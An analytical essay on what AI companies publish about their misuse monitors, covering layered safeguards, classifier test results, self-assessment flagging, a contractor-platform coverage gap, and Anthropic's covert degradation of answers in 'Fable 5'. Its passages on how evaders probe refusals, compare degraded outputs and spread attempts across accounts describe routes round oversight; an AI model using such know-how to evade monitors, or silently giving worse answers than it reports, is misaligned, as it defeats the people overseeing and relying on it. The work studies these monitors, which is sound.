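A closed hearing properly tests the operator's claim that disclosure would let people game the rule, but only the operator can argue about the details. Public Law Project had to explain why people couldn't game five criteria it had never seen. In some national security cases, British courts appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret material and argues for the excluded person. The advocate usually can't discuss the case with that person after reading the material, so may not learn of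 an innocent explanation for a suspicious fact.

Auditors can examine thousands of cases, whereas a judge usually sees one dispute. An audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the operator has to show them. TSA had to show very little to the outside experts who reviewed the study of its behaviour-detection programme. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results by sex and race, but the employer picks the auditor and largely decides whether its tool falls under the law. When researchers looked at 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18.

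The figure that New York requires, each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is also a poor fit for screening. If it were calculated from the marriage tool's pass rates, a group that passes 78% of the time would score 0.87 against one that passes 90%. That score looks close to equal, but couples in the first group are more than twice as likely to be investigated. A screening audit should report how often the rule flags harmless people in each group.

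Whether an operator can safely publish an old rule depends on how much the rule has changed since. Cnaf's successive models predict similar kinds of overpayment from similar records, so an old model is probably a fair guide to the next. By contrast, an operator can publish a random draw as soon as the inspections are over.

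## What AI companies publish and withhold about their misuse monitors

AI companies decide most of what outsiders learn about their misuse monitors, the automated systems that check how people use an AI service. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its monitors in some detail, including a failure that left millions of conversations unchecked.

### The layers a request passes through

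Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several layers of protection against misuse. Claude may refuse a request for help with something Anthropic forbids, because Anthropic trained it to. Separate programs called classifiers read the request and the answer during the conversation and can stop it. Other programs look at the conversation later, alongside others from the same account, and Anthropic can then warn or ban the account holder.

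| Layer | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | The usage policy, general training methods, test results for new models | The training examples |
| Real-time classifiers | How they work, the kinds of harm they look for, some error rates | The training data, the cut-offs, the classifiers themselves |
| Later review | The general method, some error rates | The exact instructions, the cut-offs for human review |
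| Action on accounts | The possible penalties, selected cases | How much misuse leads to which penalty |

AI companies are most open about their usage policies. Anthropic revised its policy in October 2026, effective 12 November, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The policy describes what users may not do, but not what a classifier will detect.

Several classifiers can run at once, each for a particular kind of harm. Later review is meant to catch misuse that is visible only across many interactions, such as an automated influence operation whose thousands of posts may each look harmless. Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the whole account.

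Anthropic discloses its penalties in general terms. The policy in force before the October revision, copied in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, allows Anthropic to slow, suspend or end a user's access, and to block or modify what the model writes. Anthropic also tells users that it may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break the rules, but the notice doesn't give the number of violations that would trigger this.

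Some of these layers are much easier to probe than others. A user sees a refusal immediately and can try again within seconds, which takes far less time and effort than a trial trip through an airport. But nobody tells the user about a flag in later review, and a reviewer can notice a long run of blocked requests. Because the filters can become more sensitive for repeat violators, what someone learns about the cut-off from one account may be wrong for another.

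Several layers of safeguards help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, classifiers block 90% of the rest, and later review flags 80% of what remains. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the model, 10 get an answer, and only 2 go unnoticed. If the layers all miss the same requests, many more than 2 will go unnoticed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, describes similar layers of safeguards at its member companies. Researchers have repeatedly found ways past such safeguards, and the Forum acknowledges that determined users can get around them.

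### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which it built mainly to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it might allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, in several languages and styles, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

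This design is closer than most selection rules to Kerckhoffs's ideal of a secret that is easy to change. Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain without the new inspections that Cnaf needs.

Anthropic's test results cover two versions of its classifiers. It first paid outside testers to attack a prototype, and 183 of them spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. None of them found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Adding these classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and increased the computing power used by 23.7%.

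The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are therefore evidence about a system that Anthropic could not have used. Anthropic put the practical version online as a public challenge in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak.

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in January 2026 and works in two stages. A probe, a small calculation on the numbers inside Claude as it processes text, screens every exchange. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, whereas the older system judged answers on their own. Anthropic says the system requires about 1% more computation. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in July 2025, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower model judges them.

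| | Practical version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human testing | About 3,700 | About 1,700 |
| Extra refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The older system would wrongly stop about 3,800 of every million ordinary conversations, and the newer one about 500. Anthropic reports that testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the newer system and found one serious weakness. An attacker who finds such a weakness can use it repeatedly until the company fixes it.

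Anthropic has published enough for other companies to build similar classifiers, but not enough for anyone to copy its own. Some of what it withholds has little to do with misuse and would be more useful to competitors than to people trying to evade detection. In a research post on multi-stage monitors, Anthropic left out the design of its largest model "for commercial reasons". It therefore also left out the true cost of its methods and gave illustrative costs instead.

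### How wide to set the cut-off

Anthropic has told the public that Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, had a larger safety margin than earlier models. The safety margin is the extra range of scores that a classifier blocks to catch dangerous exchanges it has scored too low. For example, if a classifier scores each exchange from 0 to 100 and nearly everything dangerous scores above 70, a cut-off of 70 would let most harmless requests through. Lowering the cut-off to 40 would catch more of the dangerous exchanges, but would also block everything between 40 and 70, most of it harmless. Anthropic has also said that the later Fable 5.1 has a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable, and that this will block some harmless uses.

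These statements show which way Anthropic moved the cut-off but not where it is. They help honest users understand why a model has refused a reasonable request, while evaders learn only that borderline requests are more likely to fail, which they would discover anyway.

A company also has less to hide when its filters have a very wide margin. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Knowing that rule gives an evader almost no help, because he can't get help with a biological weapon without asking about biology. But the rule also blocks harmless questions. When a reporter asked the model "What is protein?", a filter passed him to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer. As a company narrows its filters so that biology students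 can get answers, its monitor has to distinguish between requests that look alike, and knowing how it does so becomes more useful to an evader.

### Self-assessment

Real-time classifiers have to decide quickly, and their mistakes interrupt users. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also used a slower method that flags conversations without changing the response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude then writes a brief assessment of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and the reason for the assessment in one sentence. Users don't see any of this (Business Today, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations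 that may involve harmful activity*).

The method needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few words. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that the method adds less than 2% to computing costs.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. People could not read all 10,770 conversations with equal care, which is presumably why the assessment includes a priority score.

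These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. A harmful conversation that both systems miss counts as harmless in the results, and one that only self-assessment flags counts as a false positive. The two systems may also miss some of the same cases, since both use a language model to judge conversations. Experts could read a random sample instead, but misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

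Zhang and colleagues also report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case from August 2026, according to Prothom Alo, it found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. When researchers removed some kinds of fraud and cyberattack from the training data, Claude still recognised 90% of such cases. A monitor that can recognise misuse it wasn't trained on relies less on a fixed list of features, so a leaked list would do less damage.

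Zhang and colleagues do not publish the instruction, but give "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation" as an example of what it is like. It is hard to say how much protection withholding the wording provides. Hiding the flag from users probably matters more, because an evader who knew the exact wording still couldn't tell whether a particular conversation had passed.

Withholding the wording prevents other researchers from repeating the test. By contrast, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), an academic comparison of monitors, prints the prompts it used. One gives the monitor a single message from the assistant. Two others give it the conversation so far, and one of these instructs it to judge the assistant's latest action rather than the request. Anyone can change a sentence and see whether the results change. The benchmark doesn't protect a live service, so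 publishing its prompts is much less risky for its creators than publishing monitor prompts would be for Anthropic.

Some business customers now see flags that ordinary users don't. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitor for companies that don't want Anthropic to keep their conversations. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's own security staff read the flagged transcripts and report back, while Anthropic receives only information such as the status of a case. The staff can check whether the flags make sense, but they can also infer something about the detection rule from the conversations it flags. As with the TSA's behaviour-detection officers, a leak becomes more likely as more people are able to do this.

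### The nuclear classifier

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's warheads, built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Such conversations are hard to classify because a student asking about reactors and a spy asking about bombs may use many of the same words. The people best able to tell them apart work with classified information and can't explain how they do it to the public or to most of a company's engineers.

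The agency spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of indicators that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. Anthropic then trained and tested the classifier on artificial conversations based on the list, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. This meant Anthropic didn't need real users' conversations and the agency didn't have to hand over the secrets behind its indicators. Neither has published the list.

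In tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios also gives an overall accuracy of 96%. If all these figures come from the same test, about three-quarters of its conversations were harmful, since

1 − 0.052 × 0.77 = 0.96

Real traffic is very different from the test data, because almost nobody asks Claude for help with a nuclear weapon. A test with no false positives also doesn't rule out a false positive rate that is too high for use on millions of ordinary conversations. Anthropic started by running the classifier on a limited share of its traffic, which is a sensible way to find out whether the rate is acceptable.

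The case for keeping this classifier's indicators secret is unusually strong, because they could reveal something about how to build a weapon. Publishing them might do harm even if nobody used them to avoid being flagged. Their sensitivity also makes outside checks difficult. The agency that wrote the criteria helped develop the tool, and few people outside it have both the knowledge and the clearance to judge whether the indicators are right.

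### The contractors whom nobody monitored

Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were meant to apply from May 2025, when the company first released models that needed them, but they didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web reported it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

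About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have kept out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's risk assessment. A software setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flags, so no reviewer would have known about a dangerous conversation.

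Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors and its own staff had sent through the system. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from contractors assigned to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the 378. They found a handful of conversations that could have had a harmless or harmful purpose, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

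This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 would have recognised a dangerous transcript, which Anthropic could test by hiding known examples among the 133 million exchanges. The 378 are also harder to dismiss than they seem, because Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job testing the safeguards. Such an attacker would appear in that group, and staff read less than a tenth of it.

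Outsiders did not know what share of traffic the classifiers covered. Publishing the classifiers' training data and cut-offs in full would not have exposed the gap in coverage, because the classifiers may have worked well wherever they ran. Publishing the share covered while the gap was open would have shown a dangerous person that they could avoid the classifiers by getting a contractor's job. An auditor with access to the system could have found the gap without creating this risk, as could a tester who took a contractor's job and sent a harmless request designed to trigger a flag.

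Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not consider the contractors' platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. It disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. As of August, The Next Web had seen no comparable disclosure from a competitor.

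### What threat reports teach

Companies also publish accounts of misuse they have caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and research on biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls it Anthropic's most detailed account so far.

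Other AI companies can use the report to look for the same patterns on their own services. Victims can search their networks for the technical traces it lists, and governments can see which threats are growing. Anthropic also found individuals running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier, so investigators can no longer take a sophisticated attack as a sign of a government or a large criminal group, as they once did.

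Offenders can also read the report, learn which of their activities Anthropic has noticed, and abandon any tool or web address that appears in it. They may also learn which methods worked for a while, such as a stolen access key that criminals used for about three weeks. Anthropic limits what they learn by saying far more about what the attackers did than about how it found them. For example, its long description of a Russian espionage operation covers the targets, the tools and the stolen data, but not what first drew attention to the account.

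Anthropic banned the accounts of the people it caught, so they already know they were detected. The report is therefore most useful to offenders who haven't been caught and don't know those who have. It also helps defenders, most of whom have no other way to learn about an attack on someone else. The two effects may not be equal, because a defender can use a description of an attack directly, while an offender still has to guess which part of it led to detection.

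The Russian group also shows how quickly an attacker can respond to a visible result. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that fixed detection rules now hinder such attackers much less than before. A monitor on an AI company's own servers is harder to test in this way, particularly if the company doesn't reveal its flags. When Anthropic writes, about another group, that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable, it is referring to people who hope that attackers won't notice a badly protected computer, so the remark doesn't settle whether a company should publish its monitor's cut-offs.

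Anthropic used its analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 to update its classifiers and probes. Unlike Cnaf's randomly drawn files, these are all cases that Anthropic had already caught, so they may not help it find other kinds of offender. The same limitation applies to its finding that almost none of the misuse in the September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. The stricter safeguards on those models may have kept offenders away, or some offenders may have escaped notice.

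Anthropic also withholds some details to protect other people. It did not name the scientists or institutions in its biological cases, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Research of this kind can have a legitimate purpose, so naming someone who was wrongly flagged could ruin their career. Withholding the names also prevents outsiders from asking the scientists for their side.

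### What the law requires companies to publish

Companies have usually chosen their own redactions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's protections against weapons misuse are adequate, is a shortened version of an internal document. Anthropic removed proprietary details, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. Of these reasons for redaction, only the risk of helping attackers justifies keeping a selection rule secret from people trying to evade it. Anthropic's safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now include sections on redactions and external review.

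The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, including the safeguards. They normally have to provide these without redactions, so the AI Office's role resembles that of a vetted auditor. Companies publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, but can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

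California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

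New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, requiring developers to publish a framework but letting them redact sensitive parts. Developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The duty to explain redactions could make a difference. Before publishing its August risk report, Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal documents review part of the draft. According to The Next Web, the model objected that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and suggested that the company could have published a less specific account. The model was not independent of Anthropic, but unlike the public, it could see what had been removed.

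None of these rules requires a developer to publish its training data, prompts or cut-offs. They also don't explicitly require it to tell the public how often its monitors flag harmless people or what share of its traffic they check, which are the figures that would help outsiders most. A developer could probably comply by describing its monitors in general terms.

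## What an AI misuse monitor should do and say when it is triggered

Users learn something about an AI company's misuse monitor from what happens when it flags them, even if the company publishes nothing about it. The company can therefore reveal more or less of its selection rule by changing its response, without changing the rule.

The table compares seven responses. A fallback passes the request to a less capable model. Silent degradation deliberately gives the user a worse answer without telling them.

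| Response | What an evader learns | What a wrongly flagged user suffers | Can the user object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | This request failed, and on what subject | No answer, but a chance to rephrase | Yes |
| Refusal without a reason | This request failed | No answer, and has to guess why | Yes, but only in general terms |
| Announced fallback | The same as from a refusal | A weaker answer | Yes |
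| Silent degradation | Nothing directly, but can compare answers | A worse answer that the user may rely on | Only by noticing |
| Delay | Something looked risky, perhaps an earlier request | Waiting | Yes, if a message explains the delay |
| Passive monitoring | Nothing | Some loss of privacy | No |
| Account restriction | The account crossed a limit | No service, even for unrelated work | Yes, if the company hears appeals |

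Evaders learn the most from an immediate response to a single request, but harmless users can also challenge that kind of response most easily.

### Ten thousand wrong flags

Suppose 10,000 harmless people each have 100 conversations with an AI model in a month. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of these 1,000,000 conversations. Because misuse is rare, nearly all flags are wrong, so the monitor's response mostly affects harmless people.

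The next table shows what happens after the 10,000 wrong flags. Its success rates come from a test of command-line tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, where Mythos 5 succeeded 88% of the time and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, about 83%. The other assumptions are invented.

| Response | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | Half of users succeed by rephrasing | 5,000 requests without an answer |
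| Refusal without a reason | A quarter succeed by rephrasing | 7,500 requests without an answer |
| Announced fallback | Success falls from 88% to 83% | 500 more failed tasks |
| Silent degradation | Success falls from 88% to 60% | 2,800 more failed tasks, with no warning |
| Delay | Each check takes 30 seconds | 83 hours of waiting |
| Passive monitoring | Staff read each conversation for 5 minutes | 833 hours spent reading harmless conversations |
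| Account restriction | Three flags in a month bring a seven-day ban | About 800 people lose 5,600 days of service |

The figure for account restriction assumes that wrong flags fall on people at random. In practice they probably fall repeatedly on people whose work resembles misuse. If all 10,000 fell on 500 security researchers, 20 each, the three-flag rule would ban all 500, and would probably do so again the next month.

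Showing users a notice also helps the company find its mistakes. If 5% of 10,000 wrongly flagged users complain when they see a notice, the company gets 500 complaints and can look for harmless subjects that repeatedly trigger the monitor. Silent degradation and passive monitoring produce almost no complaints, so the company has to look for its own errors, for example by having experts read a random sample of flagged conversations.

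Passive monitoring seems to be the gentlest response to a flag that may be wrong, because the user still gets a full answer. It suits a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, such as Anthropic's self-assessment method. But it doesn't block dangerous answers, so it can't be the only response to a request for help with a biological weapon.

### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but with extra safeguards. Fable redirected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. It also redirected requests that looked like distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Users saw a notice when a request was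 redirected.

Anthropic treated requests about building the most advanced language models (frontier LLM development) differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original 319-page system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Instead, the safeguards would make Fable less effective by methods such as changing the user's prompt, adjusting the numbers inside the model as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. Examples of affected work included the design of machine-learning chips and systems that spread training over many computers.

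Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The revised system card has no estimate. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening roughly 30% of their answers. Companies that build AI probably send much more than average, which would make the share lower. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes another assurance from the paragraph: "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests."

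Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude could speed up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would stop the people most willing to break those terms. A spokesperson later gave a national security reason as well, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the safeguards would, for example, keep US adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

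Critics objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of their comments:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.
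- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that the policy would also hurt people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Lambert and Ball objected at least partly to the secrecy, whereas Howard's argument would apply equally to a visible restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* takes a position between them, arguing that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models but made a serious mistake by withholding that help silently.

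Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy the day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Developers using Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) would get a reason for each refusal. By 11 June Anthropic had rewritten the system card to match. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison also wanted it to drop.

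Fable's fallbacks to another model were visible from the start, and its silent safeguard changed how Fable itself answered. Some reports confused the two. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable had silently defaulted to a less capable model for AI development, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting to a lesser model.

### Why a silent safeguard can be narrower

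*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic explained why it first chose an invisible safeguard. According to the post, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

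Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, so the classifier has to cover the rewordings too, along with many harmless requests that resemble them. A flag that users don't know about gives them no reason to reword anything, so the classifier only has to recognise the way people naturally ask.

Suppose a safeguard that announces its fallback wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, while one that silently degrades responses affects 0.03% of traffic. Per million conversations, the first produces 10,000 wrong flags and the second at most 300. At the success rates assumed earlier, the first causes 500 extra failed tasks and the second at most 84. If only failed tasks mattered, the silent safeguard would be better.

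Telling the user that the monitor has intervened does less damage than secretly giving a worse answer. A user who sees a notice can check the answer or take the task to another company, while a user who doesn't know the answer is bad may spend weeks building on it. Other users who work on similar subjects also have to wonder whether a disappointing answer was deliberate or an ordinary mistake. An outside researcher comparing models could unknowingly publish the wrong result.

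Silent degradation also protects least against skilled evaders. An AI developer who has read the system card can send two versions of the same kind of task, one with its purpose hidden, and compare the results. If degradation reduces the success rate from 80% to 50%, about 40 trials of each version would usually be enough to reveal the difference. With a notice, one trial is enough, but an AI company can automate 80 trials in an afternoon. A student with one question can't run this test and has to trust the answer.

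It can also have side effects. In the system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and signs of what it calls apparent distress. Anthropic found no increase in those signs with the released version.

The silent version's advantage in narrowness may have been mostly temporary. The safeguard for frontier LLM development had been visible since June, and by September 2026 Anthropic listed that subject among the three with its lowest false-positive rates. It gave no figures, so the visible version's rate may still have been higher than the silent version's. A company that needs time to build a robust visible safeguard could delay the release or start with a broad safeguard. Anthropic started with a broad one for biology, and in August it reported that a more precise classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

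### What to put in the notice

When a monitor switches a flagged request to another model, its notice can reveal that the switch happened, the subject that caused it, or the exact words that triggered it. Anthropic reveals the first two. Users of its apps see a notice and a label showing which model answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The API refuses flagged requests by default, and the response identifies which classifier declined the request.

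Telling the user which subject triggered the monitor seems a good compromise. A biology student learns enough to ask for a correction, while someone trying to evade the monitor who asked about a virus learns little from the word "biology". Quoting the words that triggered the monitor would help both much more, because each would know what to change.

Some users need to know more than which subject triggered the classifier. The classifiers check everything Claude reads, including files, web pages and material from earlier conversations, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic could tell that user that the problem was in an attached file. This would give slightly more information to someone trying to evade the classifiers, but they could find it out anyway by removing the files one at a time.

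Anthropic advises flagged users that editing their previous message often helps. An evader can follow the same advice, so a company that allows retries needs another way to discourage probing. Anthropic does this by charging for some refused requests. At launch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it didn't charge API customers for requests that Fable refused before writing anything. By September it charged for such refusals in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

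Suppose users pay 2 cents for each blocked request. Someone who makes 200,000 attempts, about as many as Anthropic's testers made against its newer classifiers, would pay $4,000. Harmless users would pay $200 in total for the 10,000 wrong flags in the earlier example. The charge therefore falls mostly on people who try repeatedly, though a government could easily afford it. Making people pay for the company's mistakes is also unfair, which may be why Anthropic limits the charge to the subjects where it makes the fewest.

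Visible fallbacks also let evaluators measure how much a safeguard reduces performance. In the test of command-line tasks, Fable switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials and succeeded in 84.3% of all trials, compared with 88% for Mythos. If the trials that switched account for the whole difference, switching lowered Fable's success rate in those trials by about 18 percentage points. Chance could explain part of this, since there were only 445 trials.

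A monitor can respond visibly without offering a fallback model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 outright refuses attempts to extract its internal reasoning, but passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A fallback is useful only when the weaker model can help harmless users without giving evaders what they want.

A notice can't make up for a classifier that flags too many harmless requests. Fable went offline on 12 June because the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Before bringing it back on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Programmers would therefore see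 more fallbacks, even with a notice for each one.

### Rerouting and delays at OpenAI

OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback four months before Fable. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automated monitors rerouted suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2.

At first, not everyone could see this. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that only the latest test version of the company's command-line program showed a notice, and that other versions would follow within days. API logs also showed which model had answered. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that were locking people out. Until the notices arrived, some programmers got a silent fallback. Unlike Anthropic's silent safeguard, this was a gap that OpenAI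 had already promised to close.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor with the same two stages as OpenAI's biology monitor. The slower second stage made many mistakes on a deliberately hard set of examples, which included borderline requests and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version.

| | Share of dangerous cases flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
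| What the user asks | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| What the model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flags on the model's answers were wrong. Ordinary traffic would give different figures, and OpenAI chose to accept false positives to catch more dangerous cases. But a company using a monitor like this shouldn't ban someone for a single flag. Sending the request to a weaker model does less harm if the flag is wrong.

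OpenAI also tracks each account's flags as "strikes" and can warn, restrict, suspend or ban the user. This matters because an attacker can easily repeat a request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and it got through within 200 tries for 78% of the forbidden requests in a test set. If OpenAI locked an account after ten flagged attempts, an attacker who needed 200 would have to use 20 accounts.

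For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a delay. Users see a message that the request "requires additional safety checks" while an automated system examines it. They then see either the answer or a message that OpenAI can't show the content. People who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model without these checks. OpenAI tells users that the message does not by itself mean they have broken its rules.

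The checks may start because of the current request or because the account has recently sent many risky ones. In the second case, OpenAI may check every request from the account, whatever its subject, so an evader who sees the message can't be sure which request caused it. A harmless user can't be sure either, and might wait 30 seconds for help with a recipe because of last week's security work. At 20 requests a day, the delays would total ten minutes.

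The checks have no fixed end date, because new risky activity extends them. A user can send feedback or contact support with the request's ID, but a complaint about one answer doesn't immediately lift checks on the account.

The rules for developers who use the API are stricter. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds", which it doesn't publish. A restricted customer gets an error code identifying the cybersecurity policy and can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

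OpenAI has a good reason to keep its suspension threshold secret. If it announced that ten flags in a week led to a suspension, someone misusing the service could stop at nine, just as people split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. OpenAI could still tell a harmless customer that the account was close to a limit, and it promises warnings in some cases.

The restriction can also affect users who did nothing wrong. Suppose a start-up has 5,000 users and one of them asks for malware. All 5,000 may lose access unless the start-up has given OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the user who asked, after warnings and a human review. Identifiers reveal nothing about the selection rule, so they reduce the harm from a flag with unusually little downside.

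### Delayed bans in online games

Online games offer a precedent for delaying the consequence of a flag. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, has software that detects cheating programs on players' computers, but it may wait days or weeks before banning the player. Other companies ban offenders in batches. In May 2015, Blizzard suspended more than 100,000 World of Warcraft accounts in one wave for using bots.

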